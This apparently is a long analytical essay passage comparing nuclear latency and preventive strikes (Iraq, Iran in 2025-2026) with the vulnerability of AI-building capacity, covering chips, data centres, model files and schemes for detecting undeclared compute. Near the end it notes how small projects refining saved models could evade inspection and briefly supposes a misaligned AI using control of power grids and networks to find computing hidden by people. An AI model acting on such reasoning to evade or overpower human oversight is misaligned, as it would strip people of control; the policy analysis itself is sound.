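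| Attack | s | K | Lowest q if L = 100 | Lowest q if L = 1,000 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on known sites | 0.5 | 10 | 20% | 2% | 140 |
| Strike when sites are hidden | 0.1 | 10 | None | 10% | 20 |
| Removing the government | 0.9 | 150 | None | 17% | 120 |

An attacker does best to bomb the nuclear sites if it knows where they are, and to overthrow the government if it doesn't and the stakes are high. Hiding a programme can therefore protect a state from a moderately fearful enemy but give a more frightened one a reason to invade.

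Iraq partly fits this pattern. In 1981 Israel knew exactly where the Osirak reactor was. By 2002 the United States believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme but did not know where, and destroying any single plant would not have ended its concern. American and British aircraft had bombed suspected weapons sites in 1998 without settling the question. Iran's unaccounted-for uranium poses the same problem of location, although nobody disputes that the uranium exists.

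In the rule, K is the cost an attacker expects beforehand, and that estimate may be badly wrong. Many American officials expected a short war and a brief occupation in Iraq. Coalition forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but American troops stayed for more than eight years, and the violence killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. A realistic estimate of K would have made the threshold for q much higher.

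### Whether weapons were the reason for the war

All of this would matter less if the Bush administration would have invaded anyway. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship on the war's causes into two schools. The security school holds that Bush mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and Iraq's supposed links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. The political scientist Ahsan Butt, who takes a version of the second view, argues that after September 2001 the United States wanted to demonstrate its strength by defeating a defiant ruler. Neither concessions by Saddam nor proof that he was unarmed could have served that purpose.

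The timing gives this objection some weight. The United States had made removing Saddam its policy in 1998, and Iraq's growing cooperation in early 2003 did not slow the preparations for war. After the Duelfer report appeared, Bush still defended the invasion by saying that Saddam had kept the knowledge and intent to produce weapons. But the motives are hard to separate. Rovner (2019), introducing a review of Butt's article, writes that supporters of the war already considered the situation in Iraq unsustainable, and that Saddam's continuing interest in weapons made removing him seem more necessary.

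A comparison with North Korea does not settle the question either. In October 2002, when the American agencies issued their estimate on Iraq, North Korea was closer to a bomb than Iraq was, yet the United States did not attack it. The hegemony school can answer that Iraq was an easier target for a demonstration, and the security school that North Korea's artillery made r·R much larger.

Suspicion that Iraq had weapons was not sufficient for war, since France and Germany shared it but wanted to give the inspectors more time. The suspicion may still have been necessary, because Bush relied on it to win the support of Congress in October 2002, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, relied on it to persuade Parliament the following March. Without it, Bush would probably have found the invasion harder to justify and might have had to fight without his main ally.

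## Iran: a threshold state attacked in 2025 and 2026

Iran's ability to enrich uranium was well known in 2025. Its engineers had mastered centrifuges, inspectors visited its nuclear sites almost daily, and one of its plants lay deep inside a mountain. According to Fuhrmann's theory, such a state has a reasonable chance of deterring an attack. Israel and the United States still bombed Iran in June 2025, and they began a much larger war in February 2026.

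### How Iran reached 60%

Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah, and Ayatollah Khomeini suspended it after the 1979 revolution. His government revived it in the mid-1980s, when Iraq was attacking Iran with missiles and chemical weapons, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* by the Israeli analyst Zimmt (2026). In 1987 the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, said Iran would need nuclear weapons, among other things, to win that war. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said in 2015 that Iran had wanted the option of acquiring nuclear weapons in case its enemies ever sought to use them, but had no plan to acquire any.

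Rafsanjani was describing hedging, but the IAEA and Western governments say Iran went further and had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran has always denied this. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thinks Iran stopped because of international pressure and the risk of a military attack. His *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes Iran's policy since then as hedging, with most of the effort going into enrichment.

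In 2015 Iran accepted limits on that effort in an agreement with the United States and five other powers, who lifted sanctions in return. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to at most 3.67%. It could enrich only at Natanz, its main site, and not at Fordow, the plant inside the mountain near Qom. The 5,060 old centrifuges it kept running had slightly less capacity than the 5,000 SWU a year assumed in the earlier breakout example, so Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb.

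President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, the agreement had no lasting support inside the United States, partly because many of its limits would expire. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which no other country without nuclear weapons has done.

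By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the earlier formula, enriching it to 90% would take only about 560 SWU and yield about 250 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Zimmt estimates that Iran could have finished the enrichment in less than two weeks and was probably a few months from a first weapon.

### Whether Iran was building a bomb

American intelligence agencies regularly stated that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable nuclear device, but they dropped that statement in July 2024. According to Brewer, American and Israeli intelligence had seen Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and work with conventional explosives, all of which could help them build a weapon. American officials said this work could shorten the path to a bomb but did not amount to a weapons programme.

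The agencies kept to that view in 2025. In January they judged that pressure was building on the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to restart the programme he had halted in 2003. In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised one. Trump dismissed her assessment in June, saying he thought Iran had been very close to having a weapon.

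Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran had enough material for several bombs and had recently begun turning it into weapons. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran had reportedly begun to explore a crude device that it could build faster than a missile warhead. But Netanyahu said only that a bomb might be a year or a few months away, and Brewer reports that Israeli intelligence agreed with the Americans that Khamenei had not yet given the order to build one.

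The two governments therefore disagreed mainly about whether to wait for that order, and less about what Iran was doing. An attacker that waits needs to learn of the order quickly and still have time to act. When Iran needed a year to make bomb material, a late or mistaken report would have mattered little. Once Iran needed only days, Israel could see the lack of an order as a poor reason to wait. Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles, which would have been a reason to attack soon even if the nuclear programme had not advanced.

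### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared places. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. These dates come from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in condensed form.

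Israel killed scientists it accused of weapons work, along with much of Iran's senior military leadership. American bombers dropped their heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow and on the underground plant at Natanz. An American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium and stored much of it in tunnels. The Americans knew their bombs could not reach deep enough there, according to *The Iran-Israel War* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Mitzpeh.

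Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set it back by months, and in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months, though on a smaller scale.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors knew well, and Iran would need years to replace them. But it could make material for a bomb much sooner, because it had already done almost all of the enrichment. Zimmt thinks Iran still has at least several hundred advanced centrifuges. If it still had the 60% uranium and could run 300 of these centrifuges in a hidden workshop, each doing 5 SWU a year, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about two weeks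 and enrich the whole stock in four or five months. A few years earlier, the same workshop would have had to start from natural uranium and would have taken more than three years to make enough for one bomb.

Iran would need more time to set up such a workshop, make the metal and build a weapon, especially after the deaths of experienced scientists. But the strikes did the most damage to the large plants, which Iran no longer needed for a small arsenal, and the least to the enriched uranium. Brewer writes that the 60% stock survived in tunnels beyond the reach of American bombs.

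### The war that began in February 2026

After the June ceasefire Iran began replacing its missiles, and satellite images showed construction at some nuclear sites. In January 2026 millions of Iranians joined protests against the government, and many people in Washington and Israel came to think that more pressure would bring it down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva in February, with Grossi advising on inspections. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again.

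According to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, Trump aimed to end the nuclear programme, stop Iran's support for armed groups abroad, destroy its missile forces and bring down its government. The first strikes killed Khamenei. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) describes the early targets as mainly military forces, leaders and nuclear sites that had survived the previous June. On 29 March an attack severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab, which could have supported the plutonium route to a bomb. The bombing also went far beyond military and nuclear targets, hitting oil refineries, steel plants and research universities, according to Sadeghi-Boroujerdi's *Mosaic of Deterrence* (2026).

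Iran fought back much harder than in June 2025. It attacked American bases and energy plants around the Gulf and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export much of their oil and gas. The heaviest fighting ended in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would decide what to do with the enriched uranium. One method they named was diluting it inside Iran while inspectors watched. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, and by November the two sides were again exchanging fire in the Gulf.

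Defense Priorities argues that the war achieved none of the four aims and gave Iran lasting leverage over the strait. The think tank opposed such wars in general, but its judgement on the nuclear aim is hard to dispute because nobody outside Iran can show where the uranium is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* puts the remaining uranium at roughly twelve weapons' worth, slightly above the usual figure of ten.

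Attacking the government itself fits the pattern in the Iraq chapter, where an attacker that cannot find a programme has a reason to remove the rulers instead. In Iran the attackers killed the ruler but his government survived, so no new government opened the tunnels to a search. The war also hurt the attackers more than they had expected. Vice-President JD Vance blamed it for his party's loss of the Senate that November. Trump accepted this and said he would do it again, because Iran could not be allowed a nuclear weapon, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

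### What inspectors no longer know

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began in June 2025 and withdrew its staff at the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on new inspection procedures, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. European governments had meanwhile begun the process that restored UN sanctions on Iran. In November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

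Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not verified Iran's uranium enriched to 60% since June 2025. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi wrote in a report of 13 November 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that shows where each batch of material is. The agency also cannot account for 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

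This gap will be hard to close even if Iran lets inspectors back in. About 44 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a tenth of the stock, would be enough for one bomb. If inspectors dug out the tunnels and found nine-tenths of the material, they would still have to establish whether the bombing had scattered the rest or someone had taken it away. Grossi said in June that most people assumed the stock was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the strikes. But satellite images in February had shown vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel entrances there.

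Inspectors know even less about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared this new plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. They have never been inside. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, and in its November report it said it was "increasingly concerned", according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels as the uranium. If so, and if it has working centrifuges, Iran may be able to finish enriching the uranium there, where bombs cannot reach.

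None of this shows that Iran has moved towards a weapon. The IAEA says it cannot rule out diversion because it lacks the access it would need. Outsiders also disagree about whether Iran has tried to rebuild. Zimmt writes that after June 2025 Iran worked to restore some enrichment at Fordow and sped up construction at a site called Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants. Much of the evidence is satellite images, and a new roof over a ruined building could hide repairs or only the recovery of equipment.

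Both sides hardened their positions in November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on the 19th the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's envoy replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran, Russia and China want the fighting to end first, with credible guarantees against further attacks. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

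Iran has some grounds for its suspicion. Military action followed critical IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, and a full declaration would reveal the next targets to American planners. Fearon described this difficulty, in which a weaker state cannot prove what it has without exposing it. But each month without inspections makes it harder for Iran to show that it is not building a weapon, which gives its enemies another reason to attack.

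New construction adds to the doubt. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported unusually fast work on a fortified complex at Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Natanz. The group thought the complex might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. On 26 November Trump said that any new campaign would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, which lies about 100 metres underground, according to VTC News' *Mỹ đối mặt nguy cơ đóng cửa chính phủ* (2026). Iran says no nuclear work takes place there but has not allowed inspectors to check.

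### Why the capability did not protect Iran

Two months before the first strikes, Fuhrmann summarised his theory of latent deterrence for a wider audience. In a passage quoted by the Bush School at his university, he wrote that states using their ability to build nuclear weapons as a deterrent need their adversaries "to believe they could build them at any moment". Israel believed this of Iran, and that belief was part of the reason it attacked.

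Brewer has tested Fuhrmann's three conditions on Iran. Iran could make fissile material, and by 2025 its stakes were extremely high. Brewer concludes that Iran also barely met the third condition, restraint, because its leaders had not decided to build a bomb. If he is right, Iran met all three conditions and still failed to deter Israel. This does not refute Fuhrmann's theory, because Fuhrmann claimed only that latency may work when the conditions hold. Whether Iran showed restraint also depends on whose view one uses. Brewer considers what Khamenei had decided, but Israel had to guess what Khamenei would decide next, and it had seen Iran's secret research.

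Iranian officials had also made their restraint harder to believe. For years they had denied any interest in a bomb, but in April 2024, after Iran and Israel had begun to attack each other directly, the officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on the sites could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. A senior adviser to Khamenei said the same about any threat to Iran's existence. Both were openly trying to deter an attack with the prospect of an Iranian bomb. Such threats had become rare by the autumn, when the danger was greater, and Brewer infers that Iran had come to think they invited an attack.

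A second explanation is that Israel did not think Iran could carry out its threat. Iran needed some months to turn its uranium into a weapon, and Israeli intelligence had penetrated the country deeply enough to kill the leader of Hamas in a government guesthouse in Tehran. Israel could reasonably expect to notice an attempt to build a bomb and stop it. In the earlier inequality, that expectation lowers p, the chance that an attack leads to an Iranian bomb, while doubts about Iran's restraint raise q, the chance of a bomb without an attack. If Israel put p at 30% and q at 50%, to use invented numbers, the prospect of an Iranian bomb was a reason to attack. Netanyahu's public case for attacking had this form.

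The change with the clearest dates was the weakening of Iran's other defences in late 2024. Iran had relied on missiles and allied armed groups to punish anyone who bombed its nuclear plants. The most important of these groups was Hezbollah in Lebanon. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired some 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air defences and the mixers it used to make solid missile fuel. An American official said afterwards that Iran was "essentially naked". In December Iran lost its only allied government in the region when Assad fell in Syria.

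These losses reduced the expected harm from retaliation, r·R in the attack rule from the Iraq war, but left Iran's nuclear capability untouched. The June 2025 war then seemed to show that this harm had been small. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute writes that the war "confounded predictions" of massive retaliation, heavy American casualties and all-out war. In his view, Washington had long misunderstood how Iran fights and had been too afraid of a long war to respond effectively. His assessment is right about June 2025 but was a poor guide to 2026, when Iran's government believed its survival was at stake and closed the strait. A state may hold back its worst retaliation in a limited war because it still has something to lose.

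American policy also changed. In October 2024 Israel considered bombing the nuclear sites but chose other targets. Brewer attributes this mainly to pressure from President Biden, on whom Israel depended for weapons, so it is weak evidence that latent deterrence worked. Eight months later, Trump did not object to an attack. The two presidents faced much the same programme, which supports Whitlark's argument about the beliefs of individual leaders.

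Finally, the attackers wanted more than an end to enrichment. An offer to stay unarmed has little appeal for a government that also wants to destroy the other side's missiles or overthrow its rulers. Khamenei had long believed that the nuclear dispute was a pretext. In 2014 his website published a drawing of nine matchsticks, each standing for a Western complaint that would outlast any nuclear agreement. The aims of the 2026 war gave that belief some support, but those of the June 2025 attack gave it less, because the nuclear programme was then the main target.

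Iran's conduct after the June 2025 attack may have weakened its deterrent further. It had threatened to build a bomb if attacked, but eight months later it had neither tested one nor left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An attacker considering a second strike therefore had less reason to fear the threat than before the first.

### Whether latency had worked for twenty years

Judging latency by June 2025 alone may be unfair, because it arguably succeeded in delaying an attack for nineteen years, even though it eventually failed. Iran first enriched uranium in 2006, and nobody bombed its plants until 2025, although Israel came close around 2012 and American presidents repeatedly said that force remained an option.

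Some direct evidence suggests that latency helped. In 2010 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, argued publicly against bombing Iran, saying an attack would make it fully committed to getting nuclear weapons and drive the programme deeper underground. Deterrence by proliferation requires potential attackers to reason this way, and the US government was the one best able to attack. Neither Beijing nor Moscow has made a comparable statement about Japan.

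Brewer also finds a limited success in late 2023 and early 2024. American diplomats twice kept the IAEA's board from censuring Iran because they feared Iran would respond by expanding enrichment. Washington was slow to retaliate as groups allied with Iran attacked American troops more than 170 times, and Brewer thinks worry about the nuclear programme probably contributed. But the Biden administration was already trying to prevent a regional war, which made it easy to deter. Israel, less patient after the Hamas attack of October 2023, never showed similar caution.

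Nuclear latency did not protect Iran from sabotage or assassinations. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have written, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in the following years.

The main problem with crediting latency for the nineteen years is that Iran's other defences were intact for nearly all of them. A July 2025 essay, reposted by Iroon as *Tehran’s Hard-Liners Squandered Decades of Strategic Capital and Undermined Deterrence*, dates the collapse of Iranian deterrence to the Israeli strikes of October 2024, which broke the last barrier to using force on Iranian territory. That barrier depended much more on missiles and Hezbollah than on uranium. A Hoover Institution commentary makes the related claim that Iran spent its sanctions relief from the 2015 agreement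 on a "conventional shield" for its nuclear sites. The commentary argues against the agreement, but its account of what protected the sites fits the timing.

Between 2023 and 2025 Iran's nuclear capability grew while its conventional strength fell, and the attacks on it became more severe. If latency had been Iran's main protection, the growth should have offset at least some of the loss. It seems more likely that latency gave attackers an additional reason for caution when attacking Iran was already dangerous, but could not make up for the loss of that danger. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Brewer said he was confident no country would want to copy Iran's example.

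### Whether Iran now has more reason to build

Many Iranians have concluded that their government should have gone further. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons. A month later Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister and adviser to Khamenei, said that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb. Zimmt writes that advocates of a bomb contrast North Korea, which has one and has been left alone, with Iraq and Libya. They also quote Trump, who said in August 2025 that the United States would not go to war with a nuclear-armed country.

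The attackers killed Khamenei, who had called nuclear weapons forbidden under Islamic law and had refused for two decades to order one. His successor may order one. Even before the 2026 war, *Will Iran Get the Bomb*, from the British defence institute RUSI, described Iran as more motivated than ever to seek a weapon. Iran's enemies have since tried to overthrow its government, which gives it an even stronger motive.

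Opponents of a bomb in Iran also make reasonable arguments. Nuclear weapons did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting each other, or Iran from firing missiles at Israel in 2024. One device would not give Iran a force able to survive an attack. Iran would also need months to build it, and its enemies have shown that they will strike and may have informants in the programme. The United States is offering up to $20 million for information about the programme.

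Iran has found another means of deterrence. According to Zimmt, many in Tehran now regard control of the Strait of Hormuz as the country's main strategic asset. Iran can close the strait within days, without building anything that would provoke an attack. But the threat of closure did not prevent the 2026 war, and Saudi Arabia can send some of its oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, as Opinión Global's *How Iran’s Deterrence Collapsed Ahead of the War* notes.

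In August 2026 Zimmt judged that Iran's leaders had not decided whether to build a bomb. On balance they have more reason to want one than they had in May 2025, because staying just short of a bomb did not give them the protection it was meant to provide. It is less clear whether they have a better chance of building one. They have lost plants, scientists and air defences, but for the first time in decades they hold bomb-grade or nearly bomb-grade material that no inspector is monitoring. They have also refused to give it up. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

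## What the capacity to build AI consists of, and whether it can be struck or hidden

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 destroyed its large enrichment plants but apparently left most of its enriched uranium intact. The capacity to build advanced AI is just as unevenly vulnerable to attack. It consists of computer chips and the factories that make them, data centres and their power supply, trained models, data, methods and skilled people. A few missiles could put some of these out of action for years, while others exist in so many copies that nobody could destroy them all.

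### Chips and the factories that make them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers, which takes an enormous amount of calculation on specialised chips.

Few factories can make the best of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A leading factory takes three years or more to build and can cost over $20 billion. Fuhrmann found enrichment or reprocessing sites in 33 countries, but only a handful of countries can make chips near this standard. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

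The chips already in use are a much harder target. A thousand of them fit in one room of an ordinary building, and manufacturers sell millions a year. Buyers include banks, film studios and research laboratories as well as AI developers, so owning chips is weak evidence of what someone intends. Enrichment plants have civilian uses too, but a country has only a few of them, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out.

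A hidden stock of chips would eventually run out, because chips fail after some years of heavy use and nobody could replace them without the factories. Weapons plutonium lasts much longer, since its main isotope has a half-life of 24,000 years.

### Data centres, and the strikes in the Gulf

The largest AI data centres in operation draw nearly a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and give off almost all of it as heat. Their substations and cooling equipment are easy to see in satellite images. Hendrycks and Khoja think the data centres' size and heat make it impractical to bury them the way Iran buried its enrichment plant at Fordow. Larger ones are planned, including a 5-gigawatt complex that the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. At the article's estimate of at least $50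 billion per gigawatt, including the chips, the complex would put at least $250 billion of equipment in one place, within 200 miles of Iran.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's cloud data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain by exploding nearby, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Water from the fire-fighting systems then damaged more equipment. Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, and several banks and payment companies reported disruptions. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers,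 according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

By mid-September, more than six months later, one Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and the company had given no date for finishing repairs. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but the only source was Iran's Revolutionary Guards. OpenAI, which had agreed to be the first tenant of the UAE's planned complex, had still not signed a lease. Emirati officials have since discussed building data centres underground, despite the expense, and putting drone defences next to them.

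These strikes are good evidence that cheap weapons can disable a data centre for a long time. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could stop an AI project. The Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, and nobody has suggested that they were trying to slow the development of AI. The sites were also general-purpose and much smaller than the largest AI data centres. AP found that the disruption stayed local, and Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. An AI developer whose data centre had burned down could move its work only if enough spare chips were available elsewhere.

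### Model files, data and methods

Some customers could not move their data in time. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that data in both countries was permanently lost. Presumably nobody had kept a usable copy elsewhere.

Copying a trained model is easy. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, about the size of the largest openly released models, takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone can download an openly released model, so its publisher cannot recall it and no attacker could find every copy. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that openly released models were on average about three months behind the best models. Companies keep the files of their best models private, but Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so other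 governments may already have copies of some.

A trained model resembles enriched uranium because it stores work already done. Suppose a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Training from scratch would take nearly five months with 100,000 chips, or about forty years with 1,000. But if the developers started with a saved model that needed only 1% as many calculations to finish training, 1,000 chips could do it in nearly five months.

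Iran could do something similar with 300 centrifuges and a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. In both cases, the large, visible plant matters less once most of the work is done. The 1% figure is invented, though. A formula gives the work needed to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%, but nobody can calculate in advance how much training would turn an existing model into one able to oppose a much stronger AI. It might take more than the original training did.

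The comparison fails in two other ways, the first favouring the defender and the second the attacker. Destroying a tunnel where Iran stores uranium leaves the country with less, but destroying ninety-nine of a hundred copies of a model file achieves almost nothing, because the last one can be copied again. However, a finished bomb no longer needs the plant that enriched its uranium, while an AI needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes about eight high-end chips, and running thousands of copies together takes a large data centre. Bombing data centres can therefore disable an AI even after its training is finished.

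Training data is even easier to get than model files. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is about 44 terabytes and fits on a few large hard drives. Like natural uranium, such data is common and worth little until someone processes it.

Methods spread almost as easily. Researchers published most of the basic ones, although companies now keep many recent improvements secret. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The computation needed therefore falls by a factor of almost three each year, though the true factor could be anywhere from a little under two to about five. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that most past gains appear only in very large training runs. If they are right, a small hidden project would benefit much less than the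 average.

### People, and the parts compared

Iraq's scientists rebuilt its nuclear programme after Israel destroyed its reactor, while Syria, which had few nuclear scientists, did not rebuild after a similar strike. Skilled people probably matter as much in AI. Those who know how to run the largest training projects need years to learn the work, and they are employed by a small number of companies, many of them in or near San Francisco, London and a few Chinese cities. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), includes researchers and even investors among the possible targets of an attack on a country's AI development. He notes that nearly all the methods he lists, from missiles to sabotage and assassination, are familiar from attacks on nuclear programmes.

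AI may also make building AI less dependent on skilled people. A saved model that can write software and plan experiments can do some of the work that would otherwise require engineers, whereas a stock of uranium can't help a physicist design a bomb. The model is also as easy to copy as any other file.

| Part | Who has it | How visible it is | Time to replace | Ease of copying | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
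|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | A few companies | Very | Three years or more | Very hard | Makers of centrifuge parts |
| Chips in use | Many thousands of owners | Only in large groups | Depends on the factories | Very hard | Centrifuges |
| Large data centres | Large companies and some states | Very | A year or more | Hard | Enrichment plants |
| Model files | A few companies for the best, anyone for open ones | Hardly at all | Months of training | Very easy | Enriched uranium |
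| Data | Almost anyone | Hardly at all | Short | Very easy | Natural uranium |
| Methods | Partly public | Hardly at all | Unknown | Easy | Weapon designs |
| Skilled people | A few companies and cities | Fairly | Years | Slow, by teaching | Nuclear scientists |

An attacker who destroyed the chip factories and the largest data centres would leave people with the files, the data, most of the methods and a scattered stock of ageing chips. They could soon train or adapt small models again. To build a model as large as today's largest, they would have to gather many chips in a few places, where the attacker could see them.

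### No bomb's worth of computing

The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb is a convention, but physics keeps it from changing much, and outsiders can use it to estimate how close a state is to a weapon. No such quantity exists for AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above a tenth of that. Neither number marks a point at which an AI could defeat another AI or a state.

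Any such limit also becomes less effective over time. If methods improve at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer who stays just below 10²⁵ calculations three years from now could build a model that would take about 2.3 × 10²⁶ today, more than twenty times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover more ordinary computing.

This makes an AI project's breakout time very hard to estimate. Israel and the United States could at least agree on how much uranium Iran had and how quickly Iran could finish enriching it, but two governments looking at the same data centre might disagree even about what its owner could build there.

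### Looking for undeclared computing

A government that accepted limits on AI would want to know that others were keeping to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would have governments gather AI chips at declared, monitored sites. It would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which is about two servers. As with nuclear safeguards, inspectors would have to check activity at the declared sites and look for undeclared ones.

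Proposals for finding hidden AI sites combine several imperfect sources, including chip makers' sales records, electricity use, satellite images, informants and espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja also want chips to be able to prove where they are, and AI systems to help inspect data centres. They call early work on these methods promising. A chip can show its rough location by answering a coded signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough answer proves the chip is near the server.

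Larger projects are much easier to detect. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would draw around 150 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from anyone who watches the power grid. The 1,000 chips would draw one or two megawatts, no more than a large commercial building. Inspectors might therefore be fairly confident of finding a secret project to train a leading model from scratch, but much less confident of finding one that was improving a saved model.

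Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical traces, such as the uranium particles they found at Al Kibar. Computation leaves no such traces, so once the owner has deleted the records, a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same RAND collection as Mueller, doubt that states would accept effective inspections. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector who could read the code and data in a major data centre might learn a great deal about a country's military weaknesses and its companies' secrets, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about its tanks and aircraft. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, similarly argues that governments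 are wrong to treat AI as a class of weapons they can count and cap.

These objections are strongest against inspecting what an AI system does. Governments might accept having chips counted and their locations confirmed, since that reveals much less. But the information would also be less useful, because a count of chips cannot show whether they are serving customers or training a new model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the race to build AI mathematically and also finds that verification slows the race while both sides are developing their systems, but makes the last stage, when one side could break out, less stable.

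All these proposals assume that governments would be looking for computing hidden by other governments or companies, whereas in the case considered here a misaligned AI would be looking for computing hidden by people. If it ran much of the power grid and communications networks, it would already have much of the information that inspectors would have to negotiate for.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

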